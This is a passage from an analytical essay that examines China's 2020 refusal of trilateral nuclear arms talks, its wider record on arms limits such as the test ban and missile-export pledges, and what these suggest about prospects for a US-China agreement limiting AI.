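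- **A regional freeze.** All three countries would keep their existing missiles of INF range in the Asia-Pacific and add no more. China had at least 1,250 ground-launched missiles in this class and the United States had none, so the freeze would have stopped an American deployment before it began.
- **An equal ceiling on ground- and air-launched missiles of that range.** The United States expected to have 2,000 or more air-launched ones before long, which would roughly balance China's on the ground. Each country could choose its own mix. Zhao left out sea-launched missiles because the American lead was too large, with room for more than 6,000 against a few hundred or fewer for China.
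- **An equal ceiling on launchers.** This would combine the INF and New START categories by counting deployed launchers for land-based ballistic missiles of both intermediate and intercontinental range, launchers on submarines, and heavy bombers.
- **A ceiling that includes missile defense.** Zhao assumed that the United States would fire four interceptors at each incoming missile, so every four interceptors it added would cost it one offensive missile. Four hundred more interceptors would mean a hundred fewer missiles.

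The third proposal shows how much the choice of unit matters. The first two rows below use the Arms Control Association's figures for 2019, and the last uses Zhao's.

| What is counted | United States | Russia | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed warheads under New START rules | 1,365 | 1,461 | 20 |
| All warheads | 6,185 | 6,490 | 290 |
| Launchers and bombers, as Zhao combines them | 668 | 513 | 662 |

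Zhao's count puts China level with the United States, and no country has to scrap anything at the start. He reached parity by including China's many shorter-range launchers, which American officials were already complaining about, and 24 submarine launchers that were not yet in service. Negotiators often choose categories to produce a tie, as a skeptic could say Zhao did, and his categories would have limited the Chinese missiles that worried Washington most.

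His regional freeze is revealing too. It suggests that China's objection to freezes depends on who is ahead when the freeze begins.

None of this was Chinese policy, and the Americans would have disliked much of it. Billingslea had ruled out limits on missile defense. Zhao also wanted political commitments first and verification later, while Billingslea was demanding stricter inspections than New START's.

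Zhao was flexible about which countries should take part. Baklitskiy, Bell and Zhao (2020) suggested leaving strategic weapons to Washington and Moscow for now. The United States, Russia and China would discuss missile defense and space, and a wider group would discuss new technologies because more countries have a stake in them. Yao preferred the P5 even for new technologies, since China would feel "underqualified" in talks with the two nuclear superpowers alone.

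### A condition that nobody expected to meet

If China objected only to the terms, it could have joined the talks and proposed better ones. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists made this point within a day of the first refusal. *China's Counterproductive Response on New START* (Kulacki 2019) argues that Xi could not have lost by saying yes. He could have welcomed the chance for the United States to cut its arsenal to a level at which China could join as an equal. Trump would then have had to take the blame for refusing or agree to shrink the American arsenal by about nine-tenths. China would also have had a large audience for its argument that its own forces were small and restrained.

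Kulacki admitted that China might fear New START's strict inspections, and that the offer might not be sincere, since he found no sign that Washington had approached Beijing about the treaty. He still concluded that Xi was content with a world of "nuclear haves and have-nots". A 2019 commentary in China-US Focus similarly criticized Beijing for urging others to save the INF Treaty without offering to limit its own missiles of that range or be more open about them.

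Critics say that China picks conditions because nobody will meet them. Their best evidence is Fu's "come down to the Chinese level" offer of July 2020, because he immediately added that this was "not going to happen". An article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, calculated that to reach that level, the United States and Russia would each have to give up 65% to 75% of their deployed warheads, or at least 90% of their total. In November the chair of the EU conference asked Fu whether China would join negotiations if the two countries committed to reductions. He called that "a big 'if'", said he did not believe it, and never answered the question.

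The condition has also changed over time. In June 1982 the Chinese foreign minister, Huang Hua, told the United Nations that if the United States and the Soviet Union halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, China would stop developing and producing them too and join in further reductions. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie collection that Li and Zhao edited, calls this China's first concrete package of disarmament proposals. But according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Great Nuclear Wall*, Beijing said six years later, when the superpowers were drafting a treaty with large cuts, that 50% was only a start. In 2012 a Chinese representative asked for "drastic reductions" and promised that others would join "when conditions are ripe". The remarks that The Moscow Times (2012) quoted gave no figure. Much earlier, the CIA's *China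 at the UN*, apparently written around the time of Huang's speech, had judged that Beijing used its principles and its no-first-use pledge to justify staying out.

Defenders of China's account have a partial reply. Huang asked the superpowers to stop improving their weapons as well as to cut them by 50%, and they never stopped. Fu put the cost of the current American upgrade at $1.2 trillion. China also had good reason to want the cuts because, as Kulacki noted, a smaller American force would be less able to destroy China's in a surprise attack. The Americans were no more realistic than China. If they had in mind a freeze at existing numbers, they could hardly have expected Beijing to agree, and Rose said that Washington did not yet know what it would give China in exchange for joining.

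The critics are probably right about Fu's condition. He did not expect anyone to meet it, and China had little reason to ask for less, since it could benefit from American and Russian cuts without accepting limits itself. Beijing might still have accepted something like Zhao's launcher ceiling, which no American official offered. China's buildup since then is a separate reason to doubt how much the gap in numbers really explained its refusal.

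### An equal seat on AI

The same argument about terms has already begun over AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a column by the Straits Times journalist Lim (2026), opens with this exchange and argues that Beijing wants an equal seat where the standards are set. Fu had made the same complaint as Guo in 2020, when he objected to American officials who described arms control as a battle between democracies and non-democracies, and said he could not see how the two sides could even sit down on that basis.

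The next day a reporter asked Guo about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down. He replied that no single country or company can find a solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Two weeks later, asked about the new US-China AI Dialogue, he again put the UN first but said China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the dialogue. He described these exchanges as part of building a wider relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to the Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

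On this reading, China would refuse a freeze on frontier AI at present levels, as McGuire also predicts. It would also refuse a proportional cut. Trump has made it easier for China to refuse a freeze. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Chen (2026) reported the remark for Chinese readers of English in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

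The two views differ most on how China would respond to an equal ceiling. McGuire expects China to refuse one that would stop it from catching up. If unequal terms were the obstacle in 2020, Beijing should at least discuss a common maximum, especially if the two sides found a unit that put them roughly level, as Zhao did by counting launchers. Washington would find it harder to accept a ceiling below what American companies already have, since that would amount to coming down to the Chinese level.

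China should be even more willing to agree to rules of conduct and emergency arrangements. *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (China Daily, 2026) reports proposals of this kind from two researchers at Tsinghua University. Sun Chenghao wanted each government to name the departments responsible and decide which AI incidents it must report to the other. Zhou Bo wanted a crisis channel, with clear conditions for using it, and common rules if possible. Neither mentioned a cap on models or compute.

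However, a government can want an equal role in negotiations without accepting equal limits. It can even want to write the rules mainly so that they do not bind it. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk 2026) treats Beijing's diplomacy at the UN as a threat to the American position. China has long had an equal place in discussions among the five recognized nuclear powers, but the Arms Control Association's example of Chinese leadership there was a glossary of nuclear terms, not a limit on weapons.

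The best evidence for this view would be a Chinese counteroffer on AI that names a numerical limit, since Fu never named one short of full equality. If Beijing instead demands that Washington first lift its export controls, without saying what limit China would then accept, its answer will look much like the one it gave in 2020.

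## The case that the nuclear refusal says little about AI

China's reason for refusing in 2020 may not matter much for AI, although McGuire and his critics, who disagree about what the reason was, both assume it does. Almost any government in China's position would have turned down what Washington was offering, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether China rejects all limits or would accept fair ones. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could change what Beijing wants from an agreement.

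### How much one refusal can prove

Suppose China either refuses any binding limit or accepts limits that leave it no worse off, and that someone with no prior opinion gives each possibility a 50% chance. A government that rejects every limit would almost certainly have refused the American proposal of 2020, say 98% of the time (the other 2% allows for a yes given for show). A government open to fair limits would probably have refused too, perhaps 90% of the time, because Washington wanted to count and inspect a Chinese arsenal much smaller than its own and had not said what China would get in return.

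In a hypothetical set of 200 governments, 100 reject all limits and 100 do not. If 98 of the first group and 90 of the second refuse nuclear talks, governments that reject all limits account for 98 of the 188 refusals, or 52%. Under these assumptions, learning that China refused raises the estimated probability that it rejects all limits only from 50% to 52%.

China's refusal would have been more informative if Washington had offered equal terms. A government open to fair limits might then have refused only 40% of the time. Of the resulting 138 refusals, 98 would come from governments that reject all limits, and the estimate would rise to 71%.

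All these inputs are assumptions, and the 90% matters most. Kulacki's argument that Xi could not have lost by saying yes is a reason to lower it, and lowering it to 70% would raise the estimate to 58%. The calculation doesn't favor optimists either, since someone who was already 80% sure that China rejects all limits would end up 81% sure.

The obvious reply is that China could have listened without signing anything. Informal talks cost little, so declining even those would be more telling than declining a treaty. If a government that rejects all limits would decline such talks 70% of the time, and one open to fair limits only 30%, the estimate would climb from 52% to 72%. (These figures are invented too, and they treat the two refusals as independent, although distrust of Billingslea could explain both.)

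The reply is right in principle, but the record supports only part of it. Fu said in 2020 that he had offered to meet by video. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) describe continued Chinese resistance even to dialogue on strategic stability. They also quote a US congressional commission that in 2023 found no Chinese interest in "negotiated risk reduction". Yet American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023 and held further talks in January 2024, which Kühn and Williams took as a sign that Beijing had relaxed its position.

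### What other weaker powers did

One way to check the 90% is to look at how other weaker powers answered similar requests.

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. An American committee proposed an international authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world and oversee all nuclear research and production. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added compulsory inspections, as well as sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its own bombs only once the system was in place.

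The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, immediately rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Its counterproposal reversed the plan's order, putting disarmament before international control. Few people had expected Moscow to agree, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer, the plan's main technical adviser before Baruch changed it, called the result "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Fu's demand that the Americans first come down to China's level followed much the same logic as the Soviet counterproposal.

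Britain and France also stayed out of the American-Soviet treaties. When Moscow asked in the early 1980s for their missiles to count in the INF negotiations, both refused. French President François Mitterrand told the United Nations in 1983 that France would consider joining only if the superpowers first made far deeper cuts and other conditions were met. The parallel with 2020 is fairly close, because in both cases a much stronger rival asked a country with a few hundred warheads to accept limits. But Britain and France had American protection and American support for staying out, so they had less to lose by refusing.

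Beijing has been more willing to consider arms control proposals that involve all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* in Foreign Affairs. But that preference commits China to very little as long as Britain and France do not want limits either.

The Soviet Union refused limits on nuclear weapons in 1946 but accepted them in 1972, so a prediction in 1946 that it would never accept them would have been wrong. Kühn and Williams note that most of its agreements with Washington date from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, when the two arsenals were roughly comparable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar explanation for the NPT from Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other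 and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

These cases make China's refusal look ordinary, though they are few and their circumstances varied. They also give little reason to hope for an AI agreement soon, because they fit McGuire's rule about weaker powers. A case for such hope would have to show that AI is an exception to that rule.

### Companies instead of arsenals

Private companies build most frontier AI, and they do it for profit. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of military technology, give this as one reason that nuclear policy is a poor guide to AI. They note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and that weapons remain the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics. AI has uses throughout the economy, and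 companies profit from spreading their models widely. A cap on AI might therefore slow economic growth considerably, which a cap on warheads does not, and this makes an AI limit harder for both governments to accept.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) scores the difficulty of mutual restraint on five conditions, including how many actors must cooperate, what a country risks by holding back alone, and how hard an agreement would be to enforce. Each condition gets between 10 and 10,000 points, and the index is the fifth root of their product. Nuclear rivalry scores 1,000, and AI powerful enough to give one side a permanent lead scores 3,981. The paper puts today's AI at roughly 1,000, although its own formula gives nearly 1,600. The points are subjective judgments, so the index proves little, but it shows how someone can accept that AI differs from nuclear weapons and become more pessimistic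 as a result.

The number of companies matters too. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, estimates that China and the United States together have perhaps two dozen frontier AI organizations. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), he argues that all of them have close ties to the state and that governments could summon their chief executives by name. That makes AI more like the nuclear case than the phrase "private industry" suggests. But Andrade also mentions that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude in a dispute after the company demanded guarantees about military use, which suggests that American laboratories don't simply follow government orders.

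Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two arms control scholars, see the companies as potential partners. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms. Its members would agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets. China was not offered anything like this in 2020, and the cartel would not require Beijing to accept a lower ceiling than Washington.

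### What a limit would count

New START could count warheads on missiles. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to apply this method to AI, which they see as a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, energy and talent. They argue that nothing the United States and China are really competing over is suited to a numerical limit.

Compute is the most common candidate for a treaty limit. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks it will work for now, because training a frontier model takes a large and visible industrial installation. But better algorithms could let a laboratory stay under the limit and still build the model the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain new abilities by using more compute when they work on a problem after training. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) therefore treats training compute as a warning sign that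 the parties would have to keep revising. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington research institute, doubts that anyone can say precisely who is ahead. Its *AI and Arms Races* calls company revenue and market share the most reliable measures, and no government is likely to cap those by treaty.

Warheads were harder to count than this contrast implies, because China's total depended heavily on the counting rules. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* similarly argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were about where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began. Governments had to negotiate that line because the technology did not determine it. Disagreement over which units to count might therefore lengthen an AI negotiation without giving Beijing a reason to refuse to take part.

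A more serious difference is in the consequences of being behind. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A few hundred warheads may be enough to deter an attack, but there is no obvious equivalent in AI, where a weaker model may lose to a stronger one. Li Bin could suggest that China renounce nuclear parity, but a similar promise about AI would be a much larger concession. On this point, the nuclear record may make Beijing look more accommodating than it would be about AI.

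### A lead measured in months

The American and Russian lead in warheads lasted for decades, while China is months behind in AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones without a substantial gap between them. They add that a country temporarily ahead would not know how large its lead was or how long it would last.

Beijing might accept equal terms more readily if it expected to catch up in AI before they took effect. It might instead wait a year and negotiate from a better position.

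Daley describes a bargain that suits short leads better. Each government would announce its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, so both would have warning, but neither would have to stop. He thinks this is plausible only while neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If either did, the leader would have no reason to give its rival notice. He adds that some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly might provide no comparable basis for restraint.

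*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI could do harm on a scale similar to nuclear technology, but warns that treaties may be too slow for something that spreads so easily. The SALT I negotiations lasted two and a half years. An AI agreement that took as long could regulate models that frontier developers had stopped using.

### Accidents and criminals

The most hopeful difference is that both countries have reason to fear what people outside either government's control could do with AI. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe that advanced AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability between great powers. He worries more that it will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Brookings reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a related reason for the talks that Trump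 and Xi agreed on in May 2026. He wanted best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

In 2020 Washington wanted China to restrain its forces, largely for American security. Cooperation on AI could make people in China safer too, for example if a Chinese laboratory prevents a criminal from using its model to design a pathogen. Andrade similarly argues that neither government benefits from a catastrophic AI accident in the other's country.

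Nuclear weapons also created some shared dangers. The NPT served a common interest in keeping the bomb from others, and Hatz describes research on American efforts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

A common interest also does not necessarily produce a reciprocal limit. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in their Brookings article that the two governments should exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either making its precautions depend on the other's. They see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons in the same way, since each government already thought the policy was sensible and gave up nothing to get it.

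Limits that would do more to stop criminals could also affect the two countries unevenly. Once a company releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread, and users can remove its safeguards cheaply, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander say that nearly all Chinese models are open in this sense. They expect Beijing to see American pressure to restrict them as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Both countries may have an interest in stopping criminals, but China would bear most of the burden of restricting open models.

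### The defense of the nuclear comparison

Many people still think nuclear history is a useful guide to AI. The historian Niall Ferguson compares the present to the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he sees two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and expects that calming the second would ease the first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main reference point because the dangers are comparably large and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on applying the lessons of the nuclear age to AI, which it summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

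Hatz offers the most careful defense of the comparison. She accepts most of the differences but argues that it can be useful even if the two cases are not closely similar. In her view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, identifies failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from that plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

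Ferguson wants governments to repeat what worked in the Cold War, and Hatz wants researchers to learn from its failures. Someone could agree with both and still think that one refusal of a vague and lopsided offer in 2020 is very little evidence of how China would answer an offer on AI.

The weakness in the case for setting the refusal aside is that most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI concern the technology, while several of China's reasons for refusing, such as Fu's suspicion of American motives, concerned the United States. Beijing could have the same objections to an American offer on AI even if private companies built every model and nobody could agree on what to count. The technical differences give more reason to doubt a forecast about a particular limit, such as a cap on compute, than to expect Chinese officials to trust the Americans who propose it.

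## Which arms limits China has accepted, and on what conditions

One refusal may prove little, but other governments have been asking China to accept arms limits since the early 1960s, and it has sometimes agreed. Many American officials think China has no interest in limiting its own arms. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* quotes Elbridge Colby, a defense strategist in the first Trump administration, who found the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" toward the kind of risk reduction Washington and Moscow had developed. When Fu defended China's record in August 2019, his first example was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which China helped negotiate and signed in 1996.

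Both men could find cases to support them. The table lists the main ones, including two proposals that China made itself.

| Proposal | What it asks | Strongest powers equally bound? | Cost to China | Inspection | China's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Yes, but they had already tested for years | High | None | Refused, never joined |
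| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No help to others in getting the bomb; good-faith disarmament talks | Yes | Low | None of its arsenal | Refused, then joined in 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Yes | Low | None | Joined in 1984 |
| Missile export guidelines, 1987 | No exports of larger missiles | Yes, but they wrote the rules without China | Lost sales | None | Promised in 1991–92 to follow them |
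| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No chemical weapons | Yes | Moderate | Intrusive | Ratified in 1997 |
| No first use (China's proposal), 1994 | No nuclear attack unless attacked with nuclear weapons | Yes | None, already its policy | None | Russia made a mutual pledge; the United States did not |
| Fissile material cut-off, under discussion since the 1990s | No new uranium or plutonium for weapons | Yes, but they have larger stocks | High | Undecided | Support in principle, no declared halt |
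| CTBT, 1996 | No nuclear explosions | Yes, but they had tested more | High | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified |
| Space weapons ban (China's proposal), from 2000 | No weapons in orbit | Yes | Low | Left for later | The United States opposed it |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | No nuclear weapons at all | Yes | Its whole arsenal | Yes | Boycotted, like the other four nuclear powers in the NPT |
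| Five-power statement, January 2022 | A declaration that nuclear war must never be fought | Yes | None | None | Agreed |

### Refusals and inexpensive promises

China would have given up a great deal by joining the 1963 test ban treaty. It was a year away from its first nuclear explosion, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs in the open air for years before agreeing to test only underground. China denounced the treaty, and *Ascending Order*, a book on how rising powers seek status, notes that China long saw test bans as "ploys intended to monopolize nuclear weapons".

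China's rejection of the NPT is harder to explain by what the treaty required it to give up. The treaty recognized China as one of five nuclear powers and did not limit the size of its arsenal. China attacked the treaty for more than twenty years, then joined in 1992 on the same terms. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), Gill and Medeiros connect the change to China's diplomatic campaign to end its isolation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. France, the other holdout among the five, joined the same year.

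Several of China's other commitments were easy to make. Gill and Medeiros point out that the treaties it signed on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed did not really limit its nuclear forces. Neither did the five-power statement of 2022. The Chemical Weapons Convention required more, since it lets inspectors into a country's chemical plants. China ratified it in the same year as the United States.

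China's own proposals would have put most of the burden on Washington, so American officials could fairly object to them as Chinese officials had objected to American ones. A no-first-use treaty would have made existing Chinese policy legally binding while taking away an option that American planners wanted to keep. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis, 2004), a study of Chinese nuclear policy, has a full chapter on the papers on space weapons that China submitted from 2000 to 2003. China and Russia later offered a draft treaty that would have banned weapons in orbit but not the ground-launched missiles that can destroy satellites. China had tested one of those missiles on a satellite of its own in 2007.

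The proposed fissile material cut-off, which has never become a treaty, would stop production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for warheads. Countries with large stocks would keep their advantage. China supports the idea in principle, but for several years, until 2003, it insisted on parallel talks on arms control in space. It is also the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states that has not declared a halt to production. Of all the nuclear proposals, this one most resembles a freeze on compute, because both would limit an ingredient and so preserve the leader's existing advantage.

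China also boycotted the 2017 talks on a complete ban on nuclear weapons. According to APLN's *China and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2020), China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states that had not voted against starting them. Its spokeswoman said that China's goals were "fundamentally in line" with the purpose of the talks. Expressing this support carried no risk for China, because the other four were certain to stay away.

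### The test ban

The CTBT is the best evidence that China will accept some real limits. Arnett, writing for SIPRI, called China's acceptance of the treaty a "watershed" in its arms control policy. Gill and Medeiros say it was the first time China had joined other countries in capping its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions.

China was behind in nuclear testing, which the treaty restricted. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests. France had carried out 210, and Britain and China 45 each, according to an opinion article in China Daily (2014). In *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997), Xiangli Sun, a physicist in the Chinese weapons research complex, compared how mature each country's program was and how well it had prepared to stop testing, and concluded that the ban would constrain China more than any other nuclear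 power.

In October 1993, China promised to help finish a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) "no later than 1996", according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account that Stanford's CISAC published. Negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. The 1996 date also gave China time to test. Many non-nuclear states wanted a text before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in spring 1995, but the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that China helped prevent this because it wanted to continue testing.

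China then tested at more than twice its usual rate. Gill and Medeiros counted six explosions between June 1994 and July 1996, against an average of about three in a period of that length. Two were in July and August, months in which China had never tested before. Meanwhile its diplomats asked for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which would have left China a way to keep testing. They also asked for articles on no first use and other matters that the Acronym Institute thought went well beyond a test ban. Gill and Medeiros suspect that some of these demands were meant to slow the talks. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections.

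China held out longer for protection against abuse of on-site inspections and for the treaty to take effect only after every state capable of testing had joined. The final text requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, Israel and Pakistan. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* says that China was not entirely satisfied but considered the text balanced and the best available. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 158 votes to 3. According to China's Foreign Ministry, China signed it directly after the United States.

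By then, refusing a test ban was hurting China diplomatically and financially. The other four nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1992. France resumed in September 1995 but finished the following January, leaving China as the only country still testing. Japan suspended its grant aid after the Chinese test of May 1995, and some analysts believed that China canceled a test that autumn to avoid losing more. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are near the Lop Nur test site in western China, lodged formal protests. After China stopped testing and signed the test ban treaty, Japan opened negotiations on a loan package of about $5.3 billion and restored the grants in March 1997.

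The decision caused a serious argument in Beijing. Officers and weapons scientists said China was "not technically ready". They feared the United States could maintain its warheads without test explosions and might build missile defenses, leaving China unsure that it could retaliate. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake and that economic growth needed a peaceful environment. The leadership sided with the ministry. Its announcement of the moratorium included a long tribute to the scientists and soldiers of the nuclear program, which Gill and Medeiros read as an attempt to console them.

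Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. The China Daily article said China would certainly ratify it if the United States did so first, but that prediction has not been tested.

### Why China signed

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, thinks material interests cannot fully explain decisions like China's acceptance of the test ban. In *Social States* (2008), he studied China's behavior in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and looked for three ways membership might change a government's conduct. Its officials might copy other members, respond to approval and disapproval, or come to believe in the institution's aims. He explains the test ban decision largely by the response to approval and disapproval, which he calls social influence. On his account, Chinese leaders did not want to be the ones who wrecked a treaty that nearly everyone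 else supported.

Much of the evidence fits the view that China was concerned about its status. The government described its moratorium partly as a response to the appeal of countries without nuclear weapons. There is little sign that anyone had persuaded the military, and Gill and Medeiros found that officials defended the decision in terms of national interest and showed no new faith in cooperative security. China had also taken part in the test ban negotiations from beginning to end, and in the weekly meetings among the five nuclear powers held alongside them, whereas three other governments had written the 1963 treaty without it.

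But China may have been ready to stop testing. In 1999 the Cox Report, by a US congressional committee, alleged that China had stolen secret information about American warheads, including the most advanced one. Beijing denied it and said its own scientists had mastered miniaturized warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros observe that on either account, China gave up less by accepting the test ban than Western analysts had assumed. Lewis argues that Chinese leaders thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. If so, they could feel safe even if the Americans kept better warhead designs.

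These explanations are compatible. Foreign pressure is the more likely reason China agreed to stop testing, since its own weapons scientists wanted to continue. The technical program probably determined when testing stopped. Chinese leaders seem to have accepted a treaty in principle by 1993, and they tested as fast as they could over the next three years.

China's acceptance of the test ban counts against McGuire's rule about weaker powers, because China accepted restraint while it was still competing. However, it had first finished the tests it most wanted, and it could still build missiles and warheads of existing designs. The case also fits poorly with the opposing view, that China insists on equal burdens. If that were so, China should have objected much more strongly to a ban that, according to Sun, burdened it the most.

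### American pressure and missile exports

Japan, Central Asia and the developing countries all pressed China over nuclear testing. The pressure over weapons exports to Iran came almost entirely from the United States, which could offer China more than the others could, and also take more away.

In October 1987 the Reagan administration froze a plan to loosen controls on technology sales to China because Iran had acquired Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles. By March 1988 China had privately promised to stop exporting them, and the administration lifted the freeze. In late 1991 and early 1992 China promised to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. In return it got relief from American sanctions.

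In 1997 the Clinton administration offered to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. China promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and it dropped plans to supply two reactors and a uranium conversion plant. Gill and Medeiros consider this the most effective use of American pressure. Medeiros's later book on the wider pattern, *Reluctant Restraint*, gives American incentives and penalties a significant and lasting role. It also credits changes inside China, including the growth of a community of arms control specialists that American diplomacy had helped to create.

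China interpreted many of these promises narrowly. After the Silkworm pledge, it helped Iran make its own version of the missile. It probably did not deliver complete M-9 and M-11 ballistic missiles to Iran, but Chinese companies reportedly sold gyroscopes, machine tools and test equipment for building other missiles. Beijing had accepted the missile guidelines without the annex that lists such components, so these sales would not have technically broken its promise. In late 1997, a Foreign Ministry official implied that China had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran, although the Americans thought it had promised to end them.

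None of these pledges limited China's own forces, so they are a poor guide to a treaty that would. They show that Beijing made concessions to Washington when it knew exactly what it would receive, and that it then read its commitments as narrowly as it could. Billingslea, by contrast, never said what China would receive. McGuire's forecast that China would trade safety promises for looser export controls, and that its compliance would be doubtful, closely matches this history.

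### The alleged test of June 2020

The United States now accuses China of breaking the test ban too. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made the charge in a speech in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. In the speech, circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he said that China had held a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020, had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT equivalent, and had hidden its activities by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

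Billingslea photographed the empty Chinese seats in Vienna on the same day. DiNanno did not mention this, and the timing may well be a coincidence.

*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the speech as the first time the United States directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. In 2019 the State Department had raised only "concerns", saying that China had probably carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

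Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some of the evidence on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He also claimed that the signal matched neither an earthquake nor mining, according to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026).

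In China's first response, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge in Geneva, GMA News reported, but complained that Washington was exaggerating a Chinese nuclear threat. Five days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. On the same day as Lin's statement, in remarks published by the Foreign Ministry, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the head of the test ban organization, Robert Floyd, who had said that its monitoring network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test.

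Floyd's next statement gave China less support. On 17 February he said the network had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below its reliable detection threshold of about 500 tons, and the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. The signal had features that can indicate an explosion, but an earthquake recorded by only one good station can show them too. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

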